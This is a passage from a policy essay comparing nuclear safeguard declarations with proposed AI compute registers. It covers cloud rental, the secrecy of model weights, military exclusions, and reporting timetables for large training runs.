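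A chip register should take little work to fill in, since the owner of a large cluster needs to know which chips it has and where they are to run it. Quarterly updates would take more time than yearly ones, but even several days of work would cost little compared with the chips. Checking the register is likely to cost governments more than filling it in costs companies, as with the nuclear forms.

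### Hardware that can do anything

The main difficulty is that a list of chips doesn't show what the chips are used for. An operator can use the same cluster to answer customers' questions with an existing model in the morning and to train a new model in the afternoon. It can also use the cluster for work unrelated to AI.

The Additional Protocol covers goods with mainly innocent uses, such as Ruritania's graphite. This works because the IAEA uses production figures as one piece of evidence about what a country could build. A chip register could likewise show which companies and countries are able to train a very large model.

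A compute declaration could not show whether anyone had broken a limit on training, because that would take evidence of how the chips were used. Baker and colleagues warn that there is a "large leap" from finding a data centre to knowing what it does. Past activity is easier to detect with uranium, because enrichment changes the material and leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that hasn't.

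Many developers also rent their chips. A nuclear manufacturer usually knows what happens in its workshop, but a cloud company may know only who its customer is and how many chips they use. The 2024 BIS proposal dealt with this reasonably well by having the owner report the cluster and the developer report the training run. BIS could have compared the two reports, much as the IAEA compares an export declared by one country with the import confirmed by another.

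A developer could weaken this check by renting from several cloud providers. If it trained a model on 20,000 H100s from each of five providers, none would have a cluster above the BIS threshold, and BIS would depend on the developer to report the run. Training across distant data centres is less convenient, but a developer might accept that to avoid attention. The November 2026 export rule addresses a similar problem by adding together access through "linked data centers" and requiring the seller to identify the customer's parent company. A domestic rule could require cloud providers to report any customer that rents more than a set number of chips, and officials could then add up each customer's chips across providers.

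The fuel company in the Euratom example had to describe its tenant's workshop but had no evident power to make the tenant answer. A cloud provider has more leverage because it can make disclosure a condition of the contract and cut off a customer that refuses.

### Secrets that fit on a disk

Model weights are a different kind of secret from the ones in nuclear reports, because anyone who copied them would have the finished product without paying to train it. A tube maker's production figures, by comparison, might help someone negotiate a better price.

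Baker and colleagues argue that information about ownership is much less sensitive than information about use, since a competitor gains little from knowing where a data centre is. An enemy might use the address to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Governments could therefore start with ownership and ask about use later. The nuclear forms similarly avoid sensitive information by leaving out research results.

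Under its 2024 proposal, BIS would have asked for much more. Answers about a developer's cybersecurity and its models' dangerous abilities would be useful to a thief, and BIS described the information as "extremely sensitive". The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. This legal protection is strong, but the law also protected the nuclear declaration that the Government Printing Office put online in 2009. The government would need to handle a database of every leading AI developer's security arrangements much more carefully than it handled that declaration.

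Managed access also transfers poorly to visits meant to check how a cluster is used. A company can cover a centrifuge and let an inspector measure something else in the room, but covering a rack of servers protects nothing important, because the secret is in the calculation, which is also what the inspector wants to check.

Baker and colleagues propose replacing the cover with technology. For example, a developer could load its model and an inspector could load a test onto a computer that both had examined, and the computer would release only a pass or a fail. This would be the digital equivalent of letting an inspector measure a machine without seeing its controls. Some chips already have features for such confidential computing, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers have done substantially more work on them. Counting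 chips doesn't require this technology, so a visit to check a register could use ordinary managed access today.

### Military computing

The American national security exclusion would cause far more trouble in a compute agreement than it does in the protocol, which is aimed mainly at countries without nuclear weapons. An agreement to limit the most powerful AI would apply mainly to the United States and China. If each could leave out any cluster it called a matter of national security, neither could rely on the other's list.

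Shared buildings would make the problem worse, because the American exclusion can also cover civil work done beside secret work. Cloud companies sell capacity to defence departments as well as to ordinary customers, so under the same principle a government might leave a whole commercial data centre out of its declaration because of one classified customer.

Article V of Scher and colleagues' draft makes no exception for military clusters. They point to the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic arms. START is a better precedent for declaring military clusters than the Additional Protocol, because each country gave up secrecy about its own forces to learn about the other's.

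A compromise would be to let each country exclude a fixed number of chips, whereas the American exclusion in the nuclear protocol has no such limit. If the limit were 2,000 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations. Each side could keep some secret computing without being able to train one of the largest models quickly. The other side would still have to confirm that the secret cluster had 2,000 chips and not 20,000, which would depend on how well all the other chips were tracked.

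### A training run on the nuclear timetable

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips from 1 January to 31 March 2027. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the developer gets 40% of that speed in practice.

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the whole run uses about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. It passes 10^26 on 29 January, after 29 days.

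If the developer followed the American timetable for nuclear reporting, its report would be due on 31 January 2028, ten months after the run ended. The declaration to an international body would follow by 15 May, 13 and a half months after the run ended. By then, the developer could have released the model, trained its successor and retired both.

| Timetable | When an authority would learn of the run |
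|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Before it starts (the treaty would forbid a run of this size) |
| BIS proposal of 2024 | 15 October 2026 if the developer had already planned the run, otherwise 15 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for a developer it covers | By about 17 January 2027 |
| Japan's 30-day rule for nuclear manufacturers | By 31 January 2027 |
| US nuclear report | By 31 January 2028 |
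| Nuclear declaration to the IAEA | By 15 May 2028 |

The yearly timetable is the least suitable part of the nuclear system, but other parts are faster. Under Japan's rule for manufacturers, notice would have come two days after the run passed 10^26 operations. The protocol also requires states to give the IAEA 180 days' notice before certain nuclear waste is processed further. Developers usually have to reserve chips and plan a large run well ahead, so advance notice should be practical for training too.

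Faster reports would not be enough if the government took months to pass them on. The president must give Congress 60 days' notice of changes to the nuclear declaration. If Congress imposed the same rule on a chip register updated every 90 days, officials would have 30 days to collect the reports, compile them and have the security agencies review them. The 60-day wait would also make it impossible to give 14 days' notice of a transfer. The United States would need a quicker form of review, perhaps one in which agencies approved categories of information in advance and examined only unusual entries.

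The thresholds would also need frequent changes, because chips get faster and better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so they use operations as a substitute. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, and the change can last up to 30 days without approval from the treaty's governing council. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed compute limit can stay useful indefinitely, and would focus on whatever the most advanced developers are doing at the time.

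The American nuclear regulations are a poor model for keeping a compute rule current, since in August 2026 they still did not include BIS's 2021 amendments. A compute rule that took as long to amend could be obsolete for most of the time it was in force. Congress could avoid this by putting the duty to report in a statute and letting BIS change the threshold by public notice. Japan's nuclear law similarly defines reportable manufacturing by reference to the protocol's list.
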